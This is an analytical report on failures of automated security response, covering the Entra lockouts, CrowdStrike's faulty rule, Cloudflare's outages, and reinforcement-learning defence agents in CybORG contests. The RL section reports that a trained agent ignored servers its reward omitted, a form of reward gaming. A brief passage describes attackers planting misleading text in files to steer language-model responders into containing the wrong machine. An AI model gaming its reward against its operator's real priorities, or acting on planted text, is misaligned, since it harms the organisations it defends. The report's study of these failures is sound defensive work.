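Many customers at first concluded that Microsoft had released a faulty detector of leaked passwords, because an application named MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. The alerts looked wrong because the accounts had unique passwords and a second sign-in step. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that they even affected people who signed in without a password. Some administrators said Microsoft's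 support staff had also blamed the new application. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) found that customers had received differing explanations, including a regional outage that nobody had recorded. Microsoft's spokesperson told TechRadar only that the company had "inadvertently generated security alerts" and had mitigated the problem.

The two accounts may describe the same event. In the audit log that Office 365 for IT Pros examined, the new application appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April. At 05:01 it changed the date from which the user's refresh tokens were valid, which invalidated the existing tokens and forced a new sign-in. The application was therefore probably the tool Microsoft used for its clean-up, not a detector that had misjudged people's passwords. Microsoft's notice does not mention the application, so this is an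 inference. Microsoft promised affected customers a review of the incident, but no public copy seems to exist.

The sources also disagree on the date. According to Microsoft's notice, the alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. The audit log shows the change a day earlier, and an index of security news dates BleepingComputer's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) to 19 April. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) puts the start on the evening of 18 April, which fits the audit log if the writer was using North American time. The logged time of 05:01 falls within Microsoft's stated hours but a day earlier, so the simplest explanation is that Microsoft got the date wrong. A second batch of alerts on the Sunday is also possible.

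Field Effect told its customers to ignore alerts from Microsoft's stated period and to investigate any others. Customers who followed this advice would have treated the false alerts of 19 April, which fell outside that period, as possible break-ins and investigated them over a holiday weekend.

The blocks did not clear by themselves either. Microsoft says Entra clears a low risk rating after six months but leaves medium and high ratings in place until a policy or an administrator resolves them. Staff had to mark each affected user as safe or reset the user's password. Petri advised them to check when the risk rating had last changed, so that they did not clear someone whose password had actually leaked.

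Very high precision in normal operation would not have prevented any of this. Checking for a matching password is a strong test, but the false alerts reached customers without passing it. A single fault at the supplier produced errors at many companies at once, so a customer's experience the previous year was a poor guide to what could happen on one Saturday.

### When security software stopped the office automation

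*Stories from the SOC* (Rodriguez, 2023) describes a smaller case from 2023 at a customer of AT&T's security monitoring service, now called LevelBlue. One evening after working hours, the customer's EDR product, SentinelOne, flagged a program on a server for trying to evade detection, rated it "malicious", killed it and quarantined it. The program was process automation software, which the customer called a critical part of the business that should never stop. AT&T does not name the software, so it may not have been an RPA product in the narrow sense.

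The server was under a "Protect" policy, SentinelOne's version of act mode, rather than "Detect", its alert-only mode. Nobody reversed the action that night. The customer contacted AT&T the next morning, once the working day had begun.

The customer also wanted to know why SentinelOne had changed its verdict on a program that had run on that server for months. AT&T's analysts could not answer, because SentinelOne's method of rating programs is proprietary. They could only suggest that the vendor might have updated its list of known threats or its model of suspicious behaviour, or that an update might have changed the automation software itself. Without knowing the cause, the customer could exempt the program from automatic action but could not tell whether SentinelOne would act against another harmless program.

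The same thing has happened with other products. Automox, which sells software for managing computers, reported that an update to Microsoft Defender's detection rules made Defender block one of Automox's core scripts as malware. On a support forum for UiPath, an RPA product, the user rajatjoshi described antivirus software that stopped a bot on a production machine (*Antivirus blocking bot execution, or there's a real virus?*). Another user replied that this is common, because a bot's normal way of working with other programs can look malicious. An unattended bot may sign in at three in the morning, start several programs and read hundreds of records in a few minutes, much as an intruder with a stolen password might.

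It can be hard to tell which component blocked a bot. In *UiPath.Assistant.exe and UiPath.Executor.exe invokes vbs.exe and is blocked by antivirus*, a UiPath customer reported that Defender had quarantined a file under the label "CustomEnterpriseBlock" while the bot was opening it. Microsoft lists several possible sources for that label, including its automated investigations, the customer's own detection rules and the EDR component's blocking mode. The remedy depends on the source, so an engineer who guesses wrong may weaken one defence while another keeps blocking the bot.

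### Attackers who provoke the response

Attackers can also provoke a wrongful block on purpose. Many sign-in systems lock an account after repeated failed attempts, to stop strangers from guessing the password. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* describes how such guessing can lock accounts in Entra. The lockout keeps out the attacker, but also the legitimate owner.

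Barnes expects attackers to plant misleading text in malicious files to make language-model responders contain the wrong machine. They might do this to take a service offline, to occupy the security team during a different attack, or to annoy a company until it turns off automatic response.

A detector's average precision is also less reassuring when attackers can provoke errors. If a detector is right 99% of the time over a quiet year, its errors are spread over many users and days. An attacker who can cause errors will instead choose the worst day and the most important account. Defenders therefore try to limit the damage from a wrong action as well as the chance of one, usually with lists of protected assets, limits on the number of actions, and blocks that expire.

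**Protected assets** are machines, accounts and programs that software may not contain by itself. Drawing on its own case, AT&T advised customers to agree in advance on the systems that automation must never touch. Making this list takes care because an account's importance is not always obvious. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defence agents on a practice network and at first allowed them to remove user accounts. The simulated attacker mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and removing that account broke the machine. The paper calls such accounts "load-bearing".

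Exempting systems from automatic containment gives attackers a safer place to operate. The risk tends to grow with time because staff add an exception after each false alarm and seldom have a reason to remove one. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined exceptions in collections of detection rules. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1% relied on something an attacker could freely imitate, while 33.0% required the attacker to have special privileges first. These exceptions stop the alert, which is more dangerous than stopping only the automatic response. An exempt server should still raise alerts, and they should go to a person quickly because no software will act on them.

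**Rate limits** cap how many machines or accounts the software may block in a given period before a person has to approve more. A company with 1,000 accounts that normally blocks two a day might set the limit at ten an hour. A fault like the one in Entra would then lock out ten people in the first hour instead of several hundred. But real ransomware can hit dozens of machines within minutes, and the limit would then delay the software's response. One compromise is to switch to a milder action once the limit is reached, such as asking users to prove their identity again.

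*SecODD* proposes a related safeguard that counts mistakes instead of actions. If an agent repeatedly raises false alarms on the same class of critical machine, it loses its authority to act on those machines. It also falls back to a more restricted mode whenever it lacks current information about planned changes. Unlike a simple cap, this leaves the agent free to respond to a large attack as long as its record is good. But somebody has to identify the mistakes promptly, which did not happen the night SentinelOne killed the automation software.

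**Expiring blocks** keep a mistake from lasting indefinitely. Defender contains a user for at most five days, but the high-risk ratings in Entra had no such limit. Expiry can also let an intruder back in, so a good length depends mainly on how soon a person can investigate. A company can reduce this risk by having the software recheck the evidence before lifting a block, but an attacker who is provoking the block can then keep it in force by continuing to supply the evidence.

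The delay can also come before the action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the base-rate problem, in which acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy, under which the system waits before responding to a signal. This spares some legitimate users a block, but it also gives a fast intruder the minutes that automatic response is supposed to deny.

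Users sometimes undo a block themselves. On the practice network, simulated employees turned machines back on after the defence agent had shut them down. The researchers thought this was realistic for people with poor security training, but eventually disabled the behaviour to continue their experiments. On a real network, it helps if a notice on the screen explains why the machine is offline and whom to call.

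## Security updates and repairs that spread without a human check

The Entra lockouts reached many companies at once because a single supplier's fault set off alerts in all their systems. Suppliers of security software can affect their customers' machines even more directly. They send out new detection data, often several times a day, and each machine loads it without anyone at the customer reviewing it first.

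Suppliers send security updates quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. A supplier that sees a new technique at one customer wants every other customer's software to recognise it before the attacker moves on to them. CrowdStrike (2024) describes such updates as routine for security products. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a congressional subcommittee that it sometimes sent 10 to 12 a day, according to The Record. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that until July 2024 each update went to all customers at once.

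CrowdStrike released new program code more slowly than detection data. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a new version of the company's "sensor", the EDR program on each computer, went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection data skipped most of these safeguards, and CrowdStrike published it after a program called the Content Validator had checked it.

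Meyers said the company had not treated these updates as code because they were "strictly configuration information". The distinction has some basis, since a list of suspicious patterns contains no instructions. But a program has to read the list, and a list it cannot handle can crash it, just as a mistake in its own code can.

### CrowdStrike's missing twenty-first value

In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave its Windows sensor a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, channels through which programs exchange data. Each rule for detecting these attacks is a set of patterns, and the sensor compares each pattern with one fact about the computer's activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the definition of these rules listed 21 facts, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

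The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the twenty-first position, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there. The new kind of rule passed a stress test in March, and four such rules then ran on customers' machines without trouble. CrowdStrike later listed those successes among its reasons for trusting the next release.

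At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the twenty-first position. This rule had passed the Content Validator, which checked it against the definition's list of 21 facts but did not check how many facts the sensor would supply.

On each machine that received the update, the next named-pipe event made the sensor look up the twenty-first value. The sensor keeps a row of 20 memory addresses, one for each value. It read the slot after the last one (an out-of-bounds read), found a number unrelated to the rules, and tried to read memory at that address. The code checked whether the slot was empty, but a meaningless number passes that check.

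If an ordinary application attempts an invalid read, Windows closes it. CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block more. An invalid read there stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike had designed the sensor to cope with faulty rules, but according to the Windows crash report, a program's normal error handling cannot catch this type of fault.

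CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included systems that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on.

Withdrawing the rules protected machines that had not yet received them but did not repair the ones that had crashed. The sensor loads early in startup to catch malware that does the same, so an affected machine could crash again before it fetched a corrected file. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas*, staff had to restart each device by hand in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 25 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

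### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) puts the company's share of global web traffic at roughly 20%. Its Bot Management product scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, which here means an automated visitor to a website, not an RPA bot. Website owners can then use the scores to block likely bots.

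Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the 18 November 2025 outage that a machine-learning model computes the score from a list of traits, or "features". A database query rebuilt the list as a new file every five minutes, and other software copied each file to every machine on the network without anyone approving it.

At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed some database permissions. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Before the change, it found only one such table. Afterwards, it also found the underlying tables in a second database, which filled the file with duplicate rows.

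The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, which looked ample because the model used only about 60. The new file exceeded that limit and the code did not handle the error, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages instead of websites. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so its account does not fully explain how the file passed 200.

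The bad file was hard to recognise as the cause because the network failed, recovered a few minutes later, and failed again. This happened because engineers were applying the permission change to the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Staff suspected a flood of malicious traffic because there had recently been several large ones. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers did not concentrate on replacing the file until 13:37. By 14:30 they had stopped the automatic updates and installed an older file, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

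An older version of Cloudflare's software, still used by some customers, did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked automated visitors would therefore have turned away many people. A shop owner might have taken longer to notice this than a crash, because the site would have kept running while it rejected customers.

A second outage followed on 5 December. To protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, Cloudflare had begun gradually changing how much of each request its firewall examines. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers switched it off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. In the older software, this triggered a coding error that nobody had noticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes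 (Cloudflare, 2025).

### Repairs that deleted working settings

Automated repairs can spread faults just as updates can. On 29 May 2025, the security company SentinelOne lost most of its own online services while moving to a new system for managing its network settings (SentinelOne, 2025). The old system was still running, and the creation of a new account triggered it to compare the live settings with its own record. It wrongly found a discrepancy and overwrote the live settings. Because staff no longer kept the correct settings in that record, the old system installed an empty table of network routes, and SentinelOne's services could not reach one another.

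The routes disappeared at 13:37 UTC. Engineers identified the problem 50 minutes later and finished restoring the routes by hand at 20:05.

Customers' computers kept running because SentinelOne designs its endpoint software to detect and respond to threats without a constant connection to the company or human involvement. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* reported that the software went on blocking malicious activity while security teams could not see what it blocked or respond manually. This was much better than millions of crashed computers. But if the software had killed a harmless program that afternoon, the customer's staff could not have used the console to discover or undo this, so for more than six hours nobody was effectively "on the loop". SentinelOne's account gives no count of the actions its software took in that time.

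Amazon's cloud business had a similar failure in October 2025, though not in a security product. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program plans the internet addresses for a database service, and three independent copies of another program apply the plans. One copy was unusually delayed. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it finished, another copy applied a newer plan. The delayed copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left the service with no addresses. As at SentinelOne, automation had removed working settings, and people had to restore them. The fault arose from the interaction between copies that Amazon had added for reliability. The addresses came back after about two and a half hours, but knock-on failures continued for roughly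 another twelve.

### What each safeguard would have caught

The companies proposed much the same safeguards after these failures. Nobody has rerun the incidents with the safeguards in place, so the table below is a judgement based on the companies' own accounts.

| Safeguard | Would probably have prevented or limited | Would not have been enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | CrowdStrike's faulty rule, Cloudflare's oversized file, SentinelOne's empty route table | Cloudflare's December outage, where the setting was valid but the code was faulty |
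| Staged deployment | CrowdStrike's faulty rule and both Cloudflare outages | Amazon's timing fault, which appeared only in rare conditions |
| Automatic rollback | Both Cloudflare outages | CrowdStrike's crashed machines, which could not fetch a new file |
| Off switch for one feature | Cloudflare's November outage | Cloudflare's December outage, which an off switch caused |
| Keeping the last good data | CrowdStrike's faulty rule and Cloudflare's oversized file | SentinelOne's outage, where the tool overwrote the live settings directly |

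Input validation means checking data before a program acts on it. CrowdStrike already had a validator, but the validator compared the rule with a definition that did not match the sensor. A check inside the program that uses the data is more reliable because it can test the program's actual limits. By 27 July CrowdStrike had written a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list and added another to the tools that build the sensor. It also began testing every field with a specific pattern instead of a wildcard. Cloudflare promised to check the files it generates as strictly as user input.

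Staged deployment means releasing a change to a small group first and widening the release only if health checks pass. CrowdStrike now sends each rule through a series of "rings", pausing after each to collect data on crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false positives. The false-positive data matters for containment because a rule that flags a harmless program would set off a burst of alarms in an early ring before it could isolate machines everywhere.

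The first ring has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of machines, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* machines is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

CrowdStrike's rule could crash almost any machine with a recent Windows sensor, so a test group of ten machines would have been enough to reveal the fault. A fault that affects 1 machine in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test group of 1,000, and the group would need about 30,000 machines for a 95% chance. Some faults also take longer to appear than most companies would keep an update in a test group. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* reports that Microsoft traced a 24-hour email outage in November 2026 to a defect it had introduced in July.

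Engineers also have to choose the right change to release in stages. In November 2025 Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to database permissions, but not the file that depended on it. The database worked properly at every stage, so checks on the database alone would have found nothing. The gradual release only made the failure intermittent and harder to diagnose.

Rollback means returning a system to its last known good state. In 2025, Cloudflare could automatically reverse faulty software releases but not faulty configuration changes. Rollback works only if the machine is still running and someone has kept a good copy. The machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure could not fetch one. CrowdStrike's sensor now detects repeated crashes and automatically switches into a safe mode, according to the company's *One Year Later*. SentinelOne's old control system in effect rolled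 back to an empty backup.

An off switch disables one feature while everything else keeps running. With a switch to bypass Bot Management, Cloudflare could have restored most websites in November as soon as engineers knew that feature was at fault. The company promised more such switches afterwards, but less than three weeks later an existing one caused the December outage. Engineers had used that switch successfully before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied it to that type of rule. An emergency leaves no time for a staged release, so engineers need to test a switch in advance on every type of rule it might have to disable. The testing tool they turned off on 5 December was not causing an emergency, so they could have turned it off gradually.

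The remaining choice is what a system should do when one of its parts fails. It *fails open* if it lets traffic through unchecked, and *fails closed* if it blocks it. Cloudflare also uses *fail stale* for continuing with the last good data. During the November outage, Cloudflare's sign-in service failed closed. Most people who were not already signed in saw an error page, and none of them reached an application without authentication. Failing closed was the right choice despite the inconvenience, because failing open could have let strangers into companies' internal systems.

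Bot Management also blocked traffic when it failed, with much less reason. Most website owners would rather let in some bots for an hour than have their site go down. Keeping the previous file would have been even better, since a five-minute-old feature list is almost as useful as a new one. Failing open is still risky here, because an attacker who can crash the filter can then get past it. Using old data is safer, but it may not help against a new attack.

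### Cloudflare's repair programme and the outage it caused

In May 2026 Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had completed a programme to prevent repeats of the November and December outages. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Bot Management now keeps its old file if it cannot read a new one, and fails open if it has no old file.

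Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, a service that runs customers' own programs, go first to customers who use it for free. This limits the harm a faulty change can do to paying customers, but it means that changes are tested on non-paying customers.

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so the outages locked out some of the engineers who needed those tools, which slowed the repairs. Under the programme, the company created backup sign-in routes for 18 key services and rehearsed their use with more than 200 staff. AI code reviewers now flag breaches of the company's engineering rules, including a rule against the coding shortcut behind the November crash.

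Cloudflare says that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible, but no similar fault appears to have tested it yet. Tech Times reported two Cloudflare incidents in early June 2026. One was a hardware failure that affected traffic through a single data centre for 20 minutes, so it is weak evidence about configuration changes. The other was a certificate fault that returned two days after Cloudflare had fixed it.

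*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains how the programme itself had already caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it will carry traffic for those addresses. When a customer wanted to remove a block of addresses, Cloudflare's staff did it by hand. The company considered manual changes to live systems risky, so it wrote a task to check regularly for blocks awaiting deletion and delete them.

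The task asked for blocks marked "pending_delete" but left the value of that setting empty. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block. The task then began to delete them all. In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer found and stopped it. At that rate it would have removed them all in a little over three hours.

Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data by itself. The data in its test environment was also not realistic enough. Many customers could restore their addresses through the website, but about 300 blocks had also lost their service settings, which engineers had to restore. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03 UTC, comes to an hour less.

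Cloudflare's mistake was to automate the deletions before finishing the safeguards around them, though it may still be right that automation is safer than manual changes in the long run. It now plans a "circuit breaker" to stop any process that changes too much too quickly, similar to a limit on how many accounts security software may block. Amazon is adding a similar limit. During its outage, automation removed working equipment from service because checks on new machines failed before their network settings had arrived.

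### What a slower release costs

Releasing an update more slowly leaves some machines exposed for longer. If a supplier releases a detection rule in four rings and waits 15 minutes after each of the first three, the last machines receive it 45 minutes after the first. That is longer than the 29 minutes criminal intruders took on average in 2025 to reach a second machine.

Repairs to code can take much longer. Jason Henderson, who runs part of Microsoft's online office business, wrote in a memo seen by Reuters that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to spread worldwide. Microsoft aims to safely deploy fixes for its most urgent security problems within an hour of detection. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Issues ‘Code Red’ After Global Outage Exposes Software Security Weaknesses* cites Mandiant's finding that attackers in 2018 and 2019 took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed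 flaw. By 2025 they were exploiting flaws an average of about a week before a patch existed. Suppliers can therefore no longer count on having weeks to release a patch before attacks begin.

The number of patches is also rising, partly because AI tools find flaws quickly. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in a single monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix carried the same risk of breaking something, the larger update would cause about eight times as many breakages. The same article describes a run of outages in November 2026 at organisations including the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the National Security Agency, and attributes most of them to system upgrades that went wrong. Former security officials and others warned that pressure to fix flaws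 quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

The choice between speed and safety was easier in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, because the changes that caused them could probably have waited an hour, even though each went through a channel built for emergencies. CrowdStrike's rules were meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not to stop a known attack in progress. Cloudflare's oversized file was a routine refresh, and its December change turned off a tool that had no effect on customers' traffic. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

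Suppliers could therefore keep the fastest route for updates against attacks already under way, and still send each update to a small group of machines a few minutes before the rest. A ten-minute trial on 1,000 machines would almost certainly have revealed CrowdStrike's fault, because computers crashed so soon after loading the rule. The trial would have crashed up to 1,000 computers and delayed the update by ten minutes for everyone else.

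CrowdStrike also lets customers decide where and when to install new detection data. A hospital might update its office laptops immediately but wait an hour on the machines in its operating theatres. Waiting helps only if other customers install the update first, because a fault cannot appear until somebody does. VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* adds that customers can now "pin" content to keep a machine on a chosen version. If staff pin a version and forget about it, the machine will miss every detection rule that CrowdStrike releases afterwards.

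## Defence agents trained by reinforcement learning

In the products described so far, people chose the response to an attack in advance. With reinforcement learning, the software learns its responses by practising on a simulated network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. Almost all the evidence comes from simulators, and the most widely used contests run on CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym).

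### A simulated factory network

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2, the second in a series of public contests that use CybORG. A defence agent protects a factory's network from a scripted attacker, and each side takes one action per step. The network has 13 machines in three groups: users' computers, the servers that support them, and the machines that run the factory, including one "operational server". The attacker begins with root access on one user's computer, and the defender can never evict it from that computer.

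To get further, the attacker repeats four moves. It lists the machines in a group, finds out which services one of them runs, exploits a flaw in a service, and raises its access to root. With root access on the operational server, it can disrupt the factory, a move known in the contest as "impact".

At each step the defence agent receives 52 bits of information, four for each machine, about signs of attack and the machine's apparent condition. This picture is incomplete. In MiniCAGE, a faster version of the same game, 5% of the attacker's exploits do not show up in the defender's next observation, according to McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The agent then chooses one action:

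- **Monitor** looks for suspicious activity across the whole network. A related action, Analyse, examines one machine closely.
- **Decoy** sets up a fake service on a machine. An attempt to break in through it fails and reveals the attacker.
- **Remove** ejects an attacker who has ordinary access to a machine, but fails against one with root access.
- **Restore** resets a machine to its original state. It works even against root access, but interrupts whoever is using the machine.

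Eleven of the agent's actions need a target, including one for each of the eight kinds of decoy. Each of these actions has 13 possible targets, so with Monitor and the option of doing nothing, the agent has 145 choices at each step.

An attacker who has broken into a machine usually needs one more move to get root access, and that move never fails, so the defender may have only one step in which Remove still works. After that, the defender has to use Restore or leave the attacker in place.

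### What the reward counts

After every step, the simulator gives the defender a score:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

Here *h* is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access, and *s* is the number of servers the attacker controls. The formula subtracts one from *h* because the defender can do nothing about the attacker's starting machine. *r* is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, *i* is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server, and each is otherwise 0. The best possible score is zero. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, a 2023 paper by Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, explains that Restore is penalised because it disrupts legitimate users.

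Under this formula, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step an attacker spends on a user's computer and one point for each Restore. Restoring a user's computer is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps or used the machine to go further. On a server, a Restore makes up for its penalty after one step. Disrupting the factory once carries the same penalty as ten restores. A real factory might weigh these events very differently, but an agent trained with this formula would still follow the formula's weights.

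Training usually uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One neural network gives each action a probability, and a second predicts how much reward will follow. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO limits the size of each change to keep one lucky game from undoing what the agent has learned. Rewards and penalties count for less the later they come, so with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

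Kiely and colleagues evaluated 16 agents from the contest, each over 1,000 games for every combination of attacker and game length. The winning agent lost about 14 points per 100-step game against an attacker given the shortest route to the operational server, and about 17 against one that explored the network. It used a hierarchical design, in which one component identifies the attacker and hands control to another trained against that attacker. This works well when there are only two attackers to tell apart, but real intruders are not limited to two types.

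### Three servers that earned no points

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the reward omits something the organisation needs. It modifies the game by adding a database server, a web server and an authentication server, which checks people's logins. The attacker can damage all three, but the reward does not count that damage. The defender still loses one point for restoring any machine.

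Suppose the attacker takes over the database server with 100 steps left. If the reward counted this server like the others, the agent would lose 100 points by leaving it alone and one point by restoring it. Under the modified reward, the agent loses nothing by leaving it alone and still loses one point by restoring it. Using Remove carries no penalty, but it takes up a step that the agent could spend protecting the operational server. The agent therefore maximises its reward by ignoring the database server, unless the attacker can use it to reach something the reward does count.

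The trained agent did ignore it. Against an attacker that targeted the three servers, it lost 588 points per game on the official score, while a defender that only monitored the network lost 3,199. On the researchers' separate measure of damage to the three servers, both scored 0.61.

Mujtaba and colleagues created this gap on purpose, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often real reward functions have such gaps. It does show that the official score can improve greatly without any improvement in something the score omits. An organisation with thousands of machines could easily forget to list one that matters.

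### Mixing in the operator's priorities

The obvious remedy is to add the three servers to the reward and train again. That takes time, and priorities can change during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues instead left the trained agent as it was and changed how it chose its actions:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

The left side is the probability of choosing action *a* after observation *o*. It is a weighted average of the probabilities from the trained policy, π_RL, and a second policy, π_align, which reflects the operator's priority. If the trained policy gives "restore the database server" a probability of 2% and the second policy gives it 60%, an even mix (α = 0.5) gives it 31%. Setting α to 0 leaves the trained policy unchanged, and setting it to 1 replaces it with the second policy.

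The second policy needs no training. The operator chooses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality covers the authentication and database servers, integrity covers the authentication and web servers, and availability covers all three. A formula scores how much each action would help the servers covered by that choice and gives the most helpful actions the highest probabilities.

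In the "adaptive" version, α is 1 when the agent observes that the attacker is currently affecting a priority server, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore pursues its original reward until it observes such an attack, then switches entirely to protecting the priority servers.

The researchers tested these methods on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines. For each network they trained five agents from different random starting points and averaged the results over 100 games per agent. They also retrained agents with a bonus for protecting the priority servers. Their "alignment score" is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the operator's priority. The results below are for 16 machines, with confidentiality as the priority.

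| Defender | Alignment score | Damage to the three servers | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0 | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Original agent | 0 | 0.61 | −588 |
| Even mix (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.29 | −991 |
| Full shaping (α = 1) | 1.00 | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | 0.90 | 0.27 | −723 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.52 | 0.28 | −970 |

With full shaping, the defender did what the operator asked at every step, but its official score was worse than that of a defender that only watched. Retraining gave the best balance on this network, with an average alignment score of about 0.91 across the three priorities. On larger networks, the retrained agents' alignment fell sharply, and at 61 machines they scored 0.06 for confidentiality, 0.21 for integrity and zero for availability. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare to learn from as the possible situations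 and actions multiplied. More training or a better-designed bonus might have fixed this. Full shaping stayed at about 1.0 and the adaptive rule at 0.51 to 0.52 on every network, since neither had to learn the priority.

The adaptive agent prevented almost as much damage as the fully shaped one, even though its alignment score was only 0.52. The score counts suitable actions rather than the harm they prevent, and once a server is safe, protecting it further achieves little. Damage stayed well above zero because an agent protecting confidentiality leaves the web server exposed.

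The adaptive rule barely beat a fixed even mix in this test. Its advantage was larger when the attacker ignored the three servers: it lost 731 points, while the even mix lost 804 and full shaping lost 2,964. The original agent lost 729, so an operator can leave the rule on and lose few extra points when those servers are not under attack.

The cost was much higher when the priority was availability, which required the agent to defend all three kinds of server. On the 61-machine network, which had four of each, the adaptive agent lost about 17,100 points, compared with 2,400 for the original agent and 9,200 for monitoring alone. By the official score, then, the organisation would have done better with no active defence. In return, damage to the priority servers fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Whether that is a good trade depends on which servers the organisation needs most, and the numbers cannot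 settle that. (Some of these totals are larger than the published reward formula allows, so the simulator probably weighted some events differently. Comparisons between agents on the same network should still hold.)

The rule also reacts late. If the attacker damages a priority server at one step, the agent detects the damage only at the next and follows the original policy until then. A simulated step has no fixed length, but in one trial on a more realistic network the agent checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, which is longer than the fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded took to reach a second machine. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching policies at early signs of an attack instead, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

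### Simpler rewards and their risks

CAGE 2 uses a "dense" reward, which gives the agent feedback on many kinds of events at nearly every step. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared it with "sparse" rewards, which respond only to a few outcomes. One sparse reward gave the agent a point for each step in which the attacker had not got beyond the users' computers, and nothing otherwise. Another subtracted a point only when the attacker disrupted the operational server.

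Dense rewards help an agent learn quickly by giving it constant feedback. But they require designers to set more reward and penalty values than sparse rewards do, and an agent can exploit a badly chosen value. For example, it might let an attacker keep a server because the penalty for evicting the attacker is too high.

The researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and network, and tested each agent over 1,000 games. They compared the agents by counting the machines under the attacker's control, because each group had learned to maximise a different reward and their reward scores were not comparable. They counted in the middle of each step as well as at the end, because the usual count, taken only at the end, leaves out any machine that the attacker takes and the defender recovers within the same step.

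In Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, the attacker held an average of 2.0 machines against agents trained with a point for a clean network and a penalty for a complete takeover, compared with 6.2 against agents trained with the complex dense reward. The difference was much smaller in MiniCAGE, at 1.29 machines for the best sparse reward and 1.41 for the standard one. Agents trained with sparse rewards also used Restore less often, even though they were not penalised for using it.

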